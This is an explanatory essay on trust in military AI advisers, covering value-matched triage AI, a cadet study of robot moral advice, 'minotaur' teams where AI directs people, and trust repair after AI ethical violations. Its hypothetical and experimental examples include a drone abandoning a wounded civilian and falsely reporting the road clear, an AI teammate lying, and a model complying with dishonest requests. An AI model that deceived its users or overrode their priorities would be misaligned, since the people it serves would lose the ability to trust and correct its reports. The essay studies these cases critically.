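The government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers first measured each medic's priorities regarding merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives saved, using desktop scenarios and then virtual reality. An AI then imitated a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed its answers and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

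When participants don't know that they are judging an AI, their general opinion of machines cannot affect their answers. But a medic in the field would know that she was delegating to an AI. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone missions, participants placed less moral trust in an AI than in a human expert who gave equally good advice, so a medic who would happily delegate to a like-minded colleague might hesitate if that colleague were software. Cohn and colleagues' participants also did not know whether they were judging people or machines, so their results have the same limitation.

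The official account, from March 2026, gives no results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in April that analysis was continuing. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* mentions "early findings" that a closer match could increase confidence in delegating, but gives no figures. Until the laboratory publishes figures, the trials are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

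### Trusting an AI that shares a bias

A person with bad priorities may trust an AI because it shares them. If Ortiz's loyalty to her unit is a prejudice, an AI that shares it will neglect the same patients she does, and she will have no reason to notice.

The programme's vocabulary shows how hard it is to tell values from style. Adams and colleagues' triage study calls one attribute "ingroup bias", and McVay and colleagues give almost the same definition for "affiliation focus". Similarly, "moral judgment" in the first study corresponds to "merit focus" in the second. An AI set high on one of these attributes would make the same choices under either name, although the newer names sound like matters of style.

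Cohn and colleagues go further and use the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness. By that measure, an AI is trustworthy to anyone it resembles, even someone who makes bad decisions. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, insist that whether people trust an AI is a separate question from whether it is trustworthy. The programme's evaluators seem to accept at least part of this. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, say that researchers need to find out whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted.

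Matching an AI's values to its user's might also make an existing problem worse. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people are already inclined to trust AI too much in grave decisions, so an AI that serves their interests will often need to detect this and push back. An AI designed to win trust by resembling its user encourages overtrust instead. Its explanations could also mislead. Yang, Kagawa and Baba warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026) that explanations fitted to a person's own criteria can steer decisions even when they are plausible but inaccurate.

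Shared values can also distract people from an AI's competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an AI's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Trusting an AI with any problem that might arise would require almost perfect agreement on values, but delegating a particular kind of problem can make sense despite serious disagreement.

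Ortiz's case shows why. She and Hale disagree only when the other patient's advantage is smaller than the 10 points she adds for her own unit. So each time the AI with Hale's priorities makes a choice she considers wrong, she loses less than 10 points of survival chance by her own standards. Over 30 such cases, she loses less than 300 points, the equivalent of three lives. If the AI with her own priorities judged wounds less accurately and made ten mistakes that each lost 40 points, she would lose 400 points, and should delegate to the AI with Hale's priorities instead.

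Kitware, which had an $11.5 million contract to build decision-makers for the programme, does not ask users to ignore competence. Its paper *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) says that accuracy alone is not enough, and that developers must also test such systems on the patients they will serve and check them for bias. It also says that people can review and challenge the AI's reasoning, because the system assesses each option before recommending one. This would help a commander who wanted to know whether an AI favoured its own side, but it would help Ortiz less, because she would probably find the AI's reasons convincing.

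### When a medic's values conflict with law or command

In one of Adams and colleagues' own examples, an AI adjusted for ingroup bias goes directly against orders. A medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's unit who has substantial internal injuries and an enemy who has a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement say to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The unadjusted AI cites those rules and treats the enemy. The AI set to 90 out of 100 for ingroup bias treats the soldier because of his closer group affiliation.

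The soldier may well need treatment more urgently, so treating him first could be right. But the AI chose him for a reason that the rules exclude. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, and in medical ethics the same principle generally applies to everyone else. In another of their examples, one patient has set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while one of his victims has a moderate arm wound. An AI set to emphasise moral judgement treats the victim first. Some of the priorities that experts disagree about are therefore ones that a medic has no right to act on.

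A medic's values can also conflict with a commander's. In a special report on ethics, the Simons Center (2026) describes how military objectives and medical need can compete in triage, and warns of moral injury to those caught between them. A commander might want lightly wounded soldiers treated first so they can return to the fight, while the medic wants to start with the dying. An AI that shared the medic's values would keep her trust by resisting the commander's priorities.

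The number of patients affected also matters. When Hale and Ortiz choose differently, each affects only their own patients. The British government hopes that AI could let an experienced medic's principles guide other practitioners as they treat larger groups of casualties. One person's view of affiliation might then determine how hundreds of people are treated, and some of the medics using the AI would not share that view.

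Researchers on the programme reply that no single set of values could suit every case. *From Talk to Triage* argues that developers should identify the values that matter in each domain, task and group of users, and build AI that they can adjust to match. That leaves open who may choose the AI's values, and whether some values should be off limits. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* calls this kind of pluralism dangerous as a main directive. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no user's preferences could lower.

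Kitware's method could probably include such a floor. The model scores the options and a separate formula chooses between them, so engineers could remove any option that the law or the rules of engagement forbid before the formula runs. The medic's priorities would then decide only among the remaining options. However, the AI would sometimes depart from her values, and if the programme's hypothesis is right, she would trust it less when it did.

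### From a stated preference to a delegated life

Most of the evidence comes from people who read about decisions and then said whether they would delegate similar ones, with no real casualties depending on their answers. Under fire, a medic's workload might affect her decision to delegate more than her trust in the AI does. Virtual reality makes the scene more vivid without putting anyone in danger.

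The result may also change over time. In these studies people judged a decision-maker after a few choices, but a medic might work with the same AI for months and see it make mistakes. Smith and colleagues want researchers to follow users over repeated encounters, including after errors, and to run experiments in military exercises and emergency drills.

The programme's aims have also become less clear. Smith and colleagues quote a description of In the Moment that calls for algorithms that can make "human-off-the-loop" decisions in combat triage. They see an urgent need for such AI when a decision must be made within seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. Kitware now says that a person must always be able to override the AI's recommendation. This safeguard is sensible for a clinician with time to read the AI's reasons, but it does little for the medic who was too busy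 to answer her drone.

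## The view that trust in an AI's moral advice is itself a risk

If a medic trusts an AI because it decides as she would, she has less reason to check it. Some researchers think this is a harder problem than distrust. They worry that people will accept a machine's moral advice too readily and feel less responsible for the consequences.

Suppose the drone only sends the medic a message recommending that the blood go to the two civilians, and she decides. Leaving the decision to her offers little protection if she would have chosen the soldier a moment earlier and switched only because of the message, even though the arrangement looks cautious because an inquiry could question her afterwards.

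### Cadets who changed their answers twice

The closest test of this worry in a military setting is *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025). They followed 62 US military cadets (average age 19) through a course in military strategy. For three months, each cadet worked in a realistic command-centre simulation with an adviser that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human who gave the same support.

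At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of five outcomes:

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All survive | About 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most survive | About 6 million |
| 3 | Losses shared | Losses shared | About 5 million |
| 4 | Most survive | Most die | About 5 million |
| 5 | All survive | All die | About 4 million |

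Cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and they chose a third time.

| Adviser | Changed answer after the first advice | Of those, changed again after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 18 of 20 |
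| Human | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 10 |
| Both | 30 of 62 (48%) | 28 of 30 |

Cadets usually followed the first advice only partway. The median answer went from option 2 to option 3, which meant a million fewer deaths but more civilians among the dead. After the second advice, 34 cadets changed their answers, including a few who had ignored the first, and all 34 moved towards protecting civilians.

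Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers at first, 16 ended exactly where they started. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the advice into a lasting change. However, 19 of the 62 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less so. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore have moved past their original answer in the direction of the second recommendation, so hardly any cadets kept the change they had made after the first.

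### The reasons cadets gave

After each piece of advice, cadets explained their answers in writing. Two raters sorted the explanations into four themes, and one explanation could count towards several.

| Theme | Robot: first advice | Robot: second advice | Human: first advice | Human: second advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths or mission success | 49% | 22% | 43% | 38% |
| Protecting civilians | 34% | 59% | 29% | 52% |
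| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 20% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 15% | 29% | 14% | 29% |

Cadets mostly wrote about deaths and duties. Statements that they were simply following the adviser never exceeded 8 percent of responses. Some who resisted the first advice argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. One who partly followed it explained that killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

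Several cadets doubted that the robot could judge morality at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Nobody raised that doubt about the human adviser. Yet cadets changed their answers about as often after the robot's advice as after the human's. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone missions, people similarly accepted most of the AI's later choices despite trusting it less morally. If low moral trust does not stop people from following advice, a commander cannot count on soldiers' scepticism to protect them from bad advice.

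Tossell and colleagues also report a significant fall in mentions of trust after the second advice, but a drop from 11 to 6 is too small to be significant by the test they describe. The theme also combined trust with distrust, so a fall wouldn't show which had declined.

### How far the cadet study goes

Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot was as influential as the human. They found no significant difference between the two, but with so few cadets they could easily have missed one. The counts in the table are compatible with the share of cadets who changed their minds being anywhere from 25 percentage points lower with the robot than with the human to 27 points higher.

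An equivalence test is meant to deal with this problem. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Tossell and colleagues set their limit at 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but they report no result. The limit was also generous, since the median answer moved by only one point. Even if the test had found the advisers equivalent, one might still have been considerably more persuasive than the other.

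A bigger difficulty is that every cadet received advice. Some people change their answers when asked the same question again, especially in a course where they may suspect that the instructor wants them to reconsider. A group that answered three times without advice would have shown how often this happens. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 30 changes the advice caused, although nearly all were in the direction it recommended.

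Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. The second favoured civilians, as most cadets had from the start, so cadets who returned to that position may have been following the new advice or going back to their own view. Tossell and colleagues prefer the second explanation and call it a "moral rebound". However, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began, which suggests that the second advice also had some influence. If half the cadets had received the advice in reverse order, the researchers could have compared the two explanations directly.

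The three months of teamwork may have mattered less than the design suggests. The study had no comparison group that received the same advice from a stranger, and one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. The choice was also hypothetical, and a 19-year-old answering a questionnaire about the fate of millions may change an answer more freely than a medic with two real patients.

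The results are still a reason for concern. About half of a group trained in military ethics changed an answer about mass death within a single session, and nearly all of them changed it again when the adviser reversed its advice.

### Feeling less responsible

Advice can also change how people feel about their decisions. Schelble and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to advisers while making ethically hard decisions. Advice from an AI was associated with lower stress and less perceived responsibility than advice from a human, even though people believed the AI performed worse.

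If people felt calmer because the AI was a better adviser, they should have rated it higher. One possible explanation is that a human adviser also witnesses the decision. A medic who overrules a colleague, or follows him into a mistake, has to face him afterwards, but she won't have to face the drone.

Lower stress can help people do their jobs, since a medic with shaking hands may treat patients worse and someone who feels crushed by every death may not last long. Feeling less responsible is more troubling, because a sense of responsibility is part of what makes people check the facts and look for another option. The evidence for this effect is mixed, since participants in the drone missions felt equally responsible with either kind of expert.

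Research outside team settings suggests that how people instruct a machine affects how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying could earn them more. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, and about 15 percent were when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

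Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, so the machine alone doesn't explain the effect. But GPT-4 complied with 93 percent of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while human agents complied with 42 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

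These people were cheating for a few cents, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, the dial has a military counterpart. A commander who would never write "leave wounded civilians behind" might set a drone to prioritize the mission, and the drone might then leave them behind, whereas a human subordinate would be more likely to ask what she meant.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

If people tend to go along with a machine, it matters less who is formally in command. In the usual picture of future teams, the person is in charge. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares such teams to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful animal body. *Conscientious Centaurs* notes that most writing on autonomous weapons and most plans for using them assume some form of human-machine teaming.

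Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, bases his case on the different strengths of people and machines. Machines are fast and precise but brittle, meaning they fail badly outside the conditions their designers expected. People are slower but cope better with ambiguity. He cites "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program before each move. At the time, this produced better games than people or programs could alone. Soldiers would likewise command at the mission level and leave many tasks to machines.

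The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to turn out the other way round. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and in their version the AI directs and the people carry out its instructions. Their argument has several steps:

1. Software is improving faster than robots. An AI can rank targets from many sensors at once, but robots struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun.
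2. It is therefore easier to replace people who plan than people who lift and carry. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software telling workers what to fetch and from where.
3. People tend to overtrust a machine that has usually been right, a tendency known as automation bias.
4. An AI with more sensors often does know more than the soldier it advises, so a soldier who ignores it may put comrades at risk.
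5. Its advice therefore gradually acquires the force of orders, even if nobody ever gives it command.
6. Faster fighting leaves less time for people to think, and an army that hands over decisions may beat one that doesn't.

The fourth step extends the argument to careful soldiers as well as careless ones. Each decision to defer to the machine might be reasonable, but together these decisions could still leave it in charge.

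Sparrow and Henschke see moral benefits in minotaur teams, in which machines direct people. Such teams may win battles, prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive. They also consider the objections that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die, and that its power over them is arbitrary because it cannot give and answer reasons as people do. They find both objections hard to state without also condemning human officers, who use soldiers for larger purposes and do not always justify their orders.

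Scharre has since given up part of the chess argument. In the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with Sparrow, he said that programs had become so good at chess that a human partner only gets in the way. He now relies more on the moral claim that people should keep some tasks even if machines could do them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he worried that competition for faster reactions could produce a war that people struggle to control. This worry is close to Sparrow and Henschke's sixth step.

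The two sides are partly answering different questions. Scharre describes the team that armies should build, while Sparrow and Henschke predict the team they will get. Sparrow also thinks machines should not make some decisions, and said in the debate that no country should start a war because an AI chose the moment.

Scharre disagrees with Sparrow and Henschke about some existing weapons. The US military's C-RAM is a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Scharre presents it as a model centaur, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict it.

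Counting approvals would not show whether an operator catches the machine's mistakes. Suppose such a system proposes 200 engagements and is wrong about 10 of them. One operator approves all 200. Another rejects 8 of the 10 mistakes and 4 sound proposals, and so approves 188, or 94 percent. Both approval rates are high, but only the second operator stops any mistakes. An army could tell which kind of operator it has by planting known mistakes in exercises.

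The cadet study gives the minotaur prediction only modest support. Advice with the force of an order should have moved more than half the cadets and not left the typical cadet in the middle of the scale. But the cadets had time to think, and the robot had no better information than they did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper calling for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as fast decisions and lost communications. If that is right, studies of unhurried advice will underestimate the problem.

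### When advice ought to change minds

One objection is that good advice should change people's minds. A medic who never reconsidered would be dangerous, and many armies employ lawyers and chaplains partly to make commanders think again. An adviser who points out a million avoidable deaths is raising something that matters. On this reading, the cadets behaved well, because they listened to one consideration, then to another, and most ended near the view they had started with.

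The reply is strongest when the adviser supplies a fact. If the drone reports that the soldier has a wound the medic cannot see, she should change her estimate of his chances. If it advises her that a comrade's claim should count for no more than a stranger's, its record of detecting wounds gives her no reason to agree. Unless she finds the argument convincing, following the advice means letting the drone settle a question that she will have to answer for.

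The advisers gave the cadets no new facts. The list of options already showed roughly how many people would die, and the advice only told cadets which number to care about most. It may still have helped someone who had overlooked the totals. But many cadets gave one kind of reason after the first advice and the opposite kind a few minutes later. Some were probably weighing the arguments each time, while others may have picked an answer because the adviser recommended it and then written down a reason that fitted.

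Their explanations can't tell these two groups apart, because people often give sincere reasons that did not actually move them. A better experiment would separate the recommendation from the reason for it. Researchers could divide cadets into four groups, and people who respond to reasons would then behave differently from people who defer:

| What the adviser provides | A cadet who responds to reasons | A cadet who defers |
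|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and a relevant reason | May change | Changes |
| The reason, with no recommendation | May change | Has nothing to follow |
| The recommendation, with no reason | Mostly stays | Changes |
| The recommendation and an irrelevant reason | Mostly stays | Changes |

Tossell and colleagues tested something like the first row, where both kinds of cadet might change their answers. A group without advice would still be necessary to show how often people change their answers anyway. Results in the third row would also need to be interpreted with some care, since a cadet might work out the missing reason alone.

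Another test would be to check a week later whether the cadet can still explain the argument and apply it to a new case without help. A cadet whom the argument had persuaded should be able to do both, while one who had merely deferred would have little reasoning to draw on. For example, a cadet persuaded that the total number of deaths matters most should also apply that belief when it means sacrificing soldiers to save a larger number of civilians.

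Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* reports an experiment in which game players made better moves when an AI told them exactly what to do, but then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed without it. When the AI only signalled that a move deserved attention, the immediate benefit was smaller, but players also did better afterwards. The result is only suggestive, because games have better and worse moves and moral dilemmas may not have better and worse options. Still, it gives designers a reason to have the drone first warn the medic that she faces a moral choice, and recommend an option only if she asks.

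Wolff offers some support for the more hopeful reading of the cadets' behaviour. When participants saw conflicting moral advice from an AI and a human side by side, they went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. When the AI and the human agreed, most participants simply followed the advice. Disagreement may therefore be useful, because it gives people competing advice to weigh.

Tossell and colleagues similarly recommend that an AI adviser present competing values together and encourage people to reflect, instead of delivering a verdict. The adviser might tell the medic that the blood will almost certainly save the soldier, that splitting it gives each civilian an even chance, and that the team disagrees about whether a comrade comes first. In Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, explanations of consequences led participants to take more decisions back from the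 robot, which suggests that such messages can make people more active.

This takes time that a medic may not have, and it doesn't help someone who has forgotten how to judge alone. In the US Army War College's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, another podcast discussion, Henschke describes trust as an "unquestioning attitude" and says that armies should train soldiers to question AI, much as they have trained them to know when to question an order. Sparrow points to airlines, which teach crews that their instruments may be wrong and make them practise the skills they need to check them. A soldier who has only trained with the AI switched on cannot check its advice in this way.

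Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the War College, tried a version of this in class. One group of officers planned an operation without AI, a second used AI to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. He concluded that officers need their own experience to recognise when an AI's answer is nonsense. He reports no scores for the three groups, and planning errors are easier to recognise than moral ones.

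Even well-trained people may sometimes be better off deferring. A frightened or prejudiced medic might make better choices for her patients by following a decent adviser than by deciding alone. But one model could advise every medic in an army, far more people than a human adviser influences. If half of them shifted towards the same option, as the cadets did, many casualties would lose the protection that comes from medics disagreeing with one another. A commander could limit this by having medics record their own choice before they see the AI's, which would also show how often the advice changed their minds.

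## Whether trust recovers after an ethical violation

A medic who writes down her own choice before reading the drone's advice can notice when she disagrees with it, but this doesn't protect her when the drone acts out of her sight. Suppose she learns that yesterday the drone found a wounded civilian, flew on to save battery, and reported the road clear. The team still needs the drone today, so someone has to decide whether to try to win back her trust, and how.

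Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after it has been damaged. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the usual methods. An apology is meant to encourage forgiveness, a denial to shift the blame elsewhere, and an explanation to help the person understand what happened. Experiments with robots have given mixed results, possibly because the type of violation, its severity and the number of repetitions all matter.

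### Why a wrongful choice may be harder to repair than an error

People seem to give more weight to good performances than bad ones when judging competence, but more weight to bad acts than good ones when judging integrity, according to psychological research summarised in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021). An excellent marksman sometimes misses, but a poor one rarely hits a distant target, so a hit is more informative than a miss. When judging honesty, a lie is more informative than a true statement, because even liars tell the truth most of the time.

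An invented calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the medic is 95 percent sure that the drone's sensor is sound. A sound sensor misses 5 casualties in 100 and a faulty one misses 20. She is also 95 percent sure that the drone gives civilians the priority her team agreed on. A drone with that priority would deliberately pass over a wounded civilian once in 1,000 chances, and one without it would do so once in 10. After each event, she can update her confidence:

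*new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the drone is sound ÷ chance if it is not)*

| | After one failure, she is | Correct results needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed casualty | 83% sure the sensor is sound | 9 |
| Civilian passed over deliberately | 16% sure the priority is right | 45 |

The drone could find nine casualties in a week, but it might come across a wounded civilian while its battery is low only once a month. At that rate, it would need nearly four years to produce 45 correct results.

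An apology barely affects this calculation, because engineers could program either kind of drone to apologise. Correcting the drone itself would change the result if the medic believed the correction was real, because a past act is weaker evidence about a drone that now follows different rules.

### Whether people think the AI can change

*Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) tested part of this reasoning. In the study, 109 people recruited online read a story about a student project to design an app. The group agrees on a design, and an AI teammate called Vero volunteers to program it. Vero submits its own design instead, and the group gets a B-minus. Some participants read that Vero lacked the programming knowledge to build the agreed design, while others read that it had deliberately substituted its own. Vero then either apologised and accepted full responsibility or denied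 that its code was at fault.

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much the cause of the failure could change and how much Vero had controlled it.

| | Changeable | Under Vero's control |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the knowledge, apologised | 4.29 | 2.32 |
| Lacked the knowledge, denied fault | 3.85 | 2.63 |
| Acted deliberately, apologised | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Acted deliberately, denied fault | 3.52 | 3.95 |

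People thought the deliberate act was more under Vero's control. (Harris's discussion reverses this result, but her figures are clear.) The size of the gap is unsurprising, since the scale measures whether people thought Vero intended the failure, and they had already read in the story whether it did. They also thought the cause of the deliberate act was harder to change, but the difference was significant only when Vero apologised.

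Participants thought Vero could improve, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5 when asked. Even the deliberate act scored above the middle of the scale for changeability, and an apology made the cause seem more changeable than a denial did. But their trust in Vero barely recovered. Across all four versions, average trust fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.6 after the violation, and Vero's response raised it only to 3.8.

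However, the improvement questions were about performance, and a reader might expect Vero to get better at programming but not at keeping agreements. Harris also tried a live version with a hidden person playing the AI, but its 21 participants in eight teams were too few to draw conclusions from. She collected the data in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and recommends repeating such studies every few years because people's ideas of what an AI can do keep changing.

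### Forty teams and repeated violations

Schelble and colleagues ran the main experiment on repairing trust after ethical violations, using forty teams. Each team had two participants and one AI teammate and completed three missions in a simulated task. In every mission, the AI did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied wrongdoing. The researchers measured trust in the AI, in the human teammate and in the team as a whole, along with how ethical the AI seemed and how well the team performed.

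Teams whose AI behaved unethically trusted it significantly less and thought it substantially less ethical. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust, which matches what participants said in Textor and colleagues' focus groups.

The team's score did not depend on whether the AI was ethical, but teams with an unethical AI finished faster, perhaps because acting unethically saved time. A commander who looked only at scores and completion times might prefer such a team, without seeing that its human members had stopped trusting the AI.

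*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper from the year before, reports a different result. In the three-mission experiment that found no link between trust and individual performance, trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. The study measured trust through monitoring, confidence and fear.

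The two findings can both be true. The researchers measured trust after each mission, so the first-mission level already includes the effect of the first act. Suppose a participant starts with trust of 5 out of 7. It falls to 3.5 after the first violation and 3 after the second, then returns to 3.5 after the third. Trust has recovered to its first-mission level but is still 1.5 points below its starting level. If a comparable participant with an ethical AI stayed at 5 throughout, the forty-team experiment would show lasting damage from the violations.

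The conference result also describes the AI teammate in general, so part of the recovery may have come from teams whose AI behaved well. If trust did rise in teams whose AI had just committed a third violation, people were probably getting used to the violations. For example, a medic might no longer feel alarmed when the drone ignores civilians, which her team should not welcome as repaired trust.

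It is unclear whether the two papers share data. They have three authors in common (Schelble, Lopez and McNeese) and very similar designs, but this does not prove that the same people took part in both. Until this is known, the papers should not count as two independent tests.

The forty-team experiment also made trust especially hard to repair, because the AI apologised for an unethical act and then committed another in the next mission. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a similar problem in research in which no strategy fully restored trust in a robot's integrity, and further violations may have left no time for recovery. The medic might accept an apology for one abandoned civilian if the drone then treated every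 other civilian properly, but these experiments did not test that possibility.

There was apparently no group in which the AI behaved unethically and then stayed silent, so it is hard to tell whether the apologies had no effect or stopped trust from falling further.

### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

The clearest comparison of errors with choices is *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), by a Dutch and American group that included military researchers. In the study, 44 students played scouts on two simulated missions. A partner with an explosives sensor walked ahead and told them where to go. Half the students had a partner that looked like a human soldier, and half had a four-legged robot controlled by a hidden experimenter.

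The first stretch went well. On the second, a device exploded a few metres in front of the participant. The explosion was frightening but harmless. On one mission, the partner later said that it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because "we were losing time". Both times, it admitted that the participant had been in danger.

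Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. Ability corresponds roughly to capacity trust, and the other two to moral trust.

| | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
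| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity before anyone knew its cause. When people learned that it was an error, benevolence and integrity recovered almost fully, while ability regained a little over a third of what it had lost. When people learned that it was a choice, integrity stayed about the same and benevolence fell further.

Perceived ability improved by similar amounts after both explanations. Some of that improvement may have come from walking on without another explosion, because the experiment had no condition in which the partner said nothing to compare against. The difference in perceived benevolence is harder to attribute to the walk. Participants went through the same event and the same walk whichever explanation they heard, so what the partner said about its reasons must account for most of the difference.

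Wording may explain some of the difference. Only the partner that made an error said "I failed", and Kox and colleagues think this may have turned its explanation into an apology. That partner also blamed a sensor, which some participants treated as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. A fairer test would have the other partner say that it chose the fast route and was wrong to do so.

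The robot fared no differently from the human, and its reasons mattered as much as the human's did. Kox and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues that suggested people judge humans by their intentions and machines by outcomes. If so, the robot's reasons should have mattered little, because the explosion was the same either way. However, both partners were on-screen characters whom participants could hear but not answer, which may have hidden a difference that people would feel with a physical robot.

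Most research on robots' moral failings has used selfish or deceitful machines. Kox and colleagues wanted a more realistic case, since a robot has no greed but its designers may well have it put the mission before one person's safety. Many officers would defend the choice in this experiment to take the fast route, so the result bears on ethical dilemmas as well as violations. An AI teammate can lose moral trust by giving an honest account of a defensible decision, because the account reveals a priority that the listener doesn't share.

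That loss of trust may be appropriate. A scout who discovers that her AI guide will risk her life to save time has learned something true about it, and should probably follow it less closely. Kox and colleagues make the same point about falls in trust generally. If designers falsely blamed a weak sensor instead of giving the honest explanation, they would restore her trust by deceiving her.

People liked the partner less when the explanation was a choice rather than an error, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations. For the robot, willingness averaged 2.5 out of 5 after the choice and 3.2 after the error, a difference that a larger study might well confirm.

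*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (2024) describes an online experiment with 156 participants in which a human or AI teammate disobeyed an order or lied. Explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed but reduced trust in one that had lied.

The likely reason is that disobedience can turn out to be justified. Suppose the medic sends the drone east and it flies west. If it explains that it had just detected someone bleeding there, she may decide that flying west served her purpose better than following her order would have. Suppose instead that it tells her the western road is empty, and later explains that it lied because she would have wasted time there. The explanation confirms that it deceives her when it thinks it knows better, so she has to wonder whether everything else it tells her, including the explanation, is true.

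By the same reasoning, explaining an apparent ethical violation should help restore trust only when the explanation shows that the act was not what it seemed. The medic may conclude that the drone did nothing unethical if it passed over the civilian because another team was already landing beside him, but learning that it did so to save battery would only confirm the violation.

### Why a denial may work for a person and fail for a machine

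Denial looks more effective in research on trust between people than it does in these experiments. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* recounts studies by Kim and colleagues in which participants assessed a job candidate accused of past misconduct. Apologising worked better than denial when the accusation was about ability, but denial worked better when it was about integrity. Apologising for a lack of integrity confirms the accusation, while denial leaves open the possibility that the candidate is innocent. In *Denial and Empathy*, a denial combined with a show of empathy markedly raised the accused person's perceived integrity.

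A denial depends on doubt about what happened, and there may be little doubt when a machine records its flight path and camera images. In Harris's story, Vero's denial was especially unconvincing when the violation was deliberate. Readers already knew that Vero had substituted its own design on purpose when it blamed incompatible code, so the denial was a second act of dishonesty.

Kox and colleagues report that studies of robots conflict on whether a denial or an apology works better after an integrity violation. This might be partly because the robot's guilt was more obvious in some studies than in others. A false denial would be worse for a team if people believed it, because they would go on trusting a machine that had wronged them and lied about it. A true denial corrects the facts, and the best way to make it is to show the record.

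### When distrust spreads

The medic will probably tell others what the drone did. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI, to learn how they reacted to one another's trust or distrust (*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*). *You, Me, and the AI* proposes that a teammate's opinion of an AI shapes a person's own opinion of it, particularly if the person trusts the teammate.

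A laboratory experiment with 40 people suggests that distrust of an AI teammate spreads more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Pairs of linked teams, each with two people and an AI, flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Within a team, people also formed opinions by working with the AI themselves. Between teams, they relied more on what others said, and distrust passed on by word of mouth had more influence. People tended to trust the person spreading an opinion more if that person was on their own team.

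One drone's violation could therefore reduce trust in drones that other units fly. Whether this is unfair depends on what caused the violation. A bent sensor on one drone is no reason to distrust the rest, but a rule about saving battery probably came with software that they all share. The other units would then be right to distrust their own drones, even if those drones had never passed over anyone.

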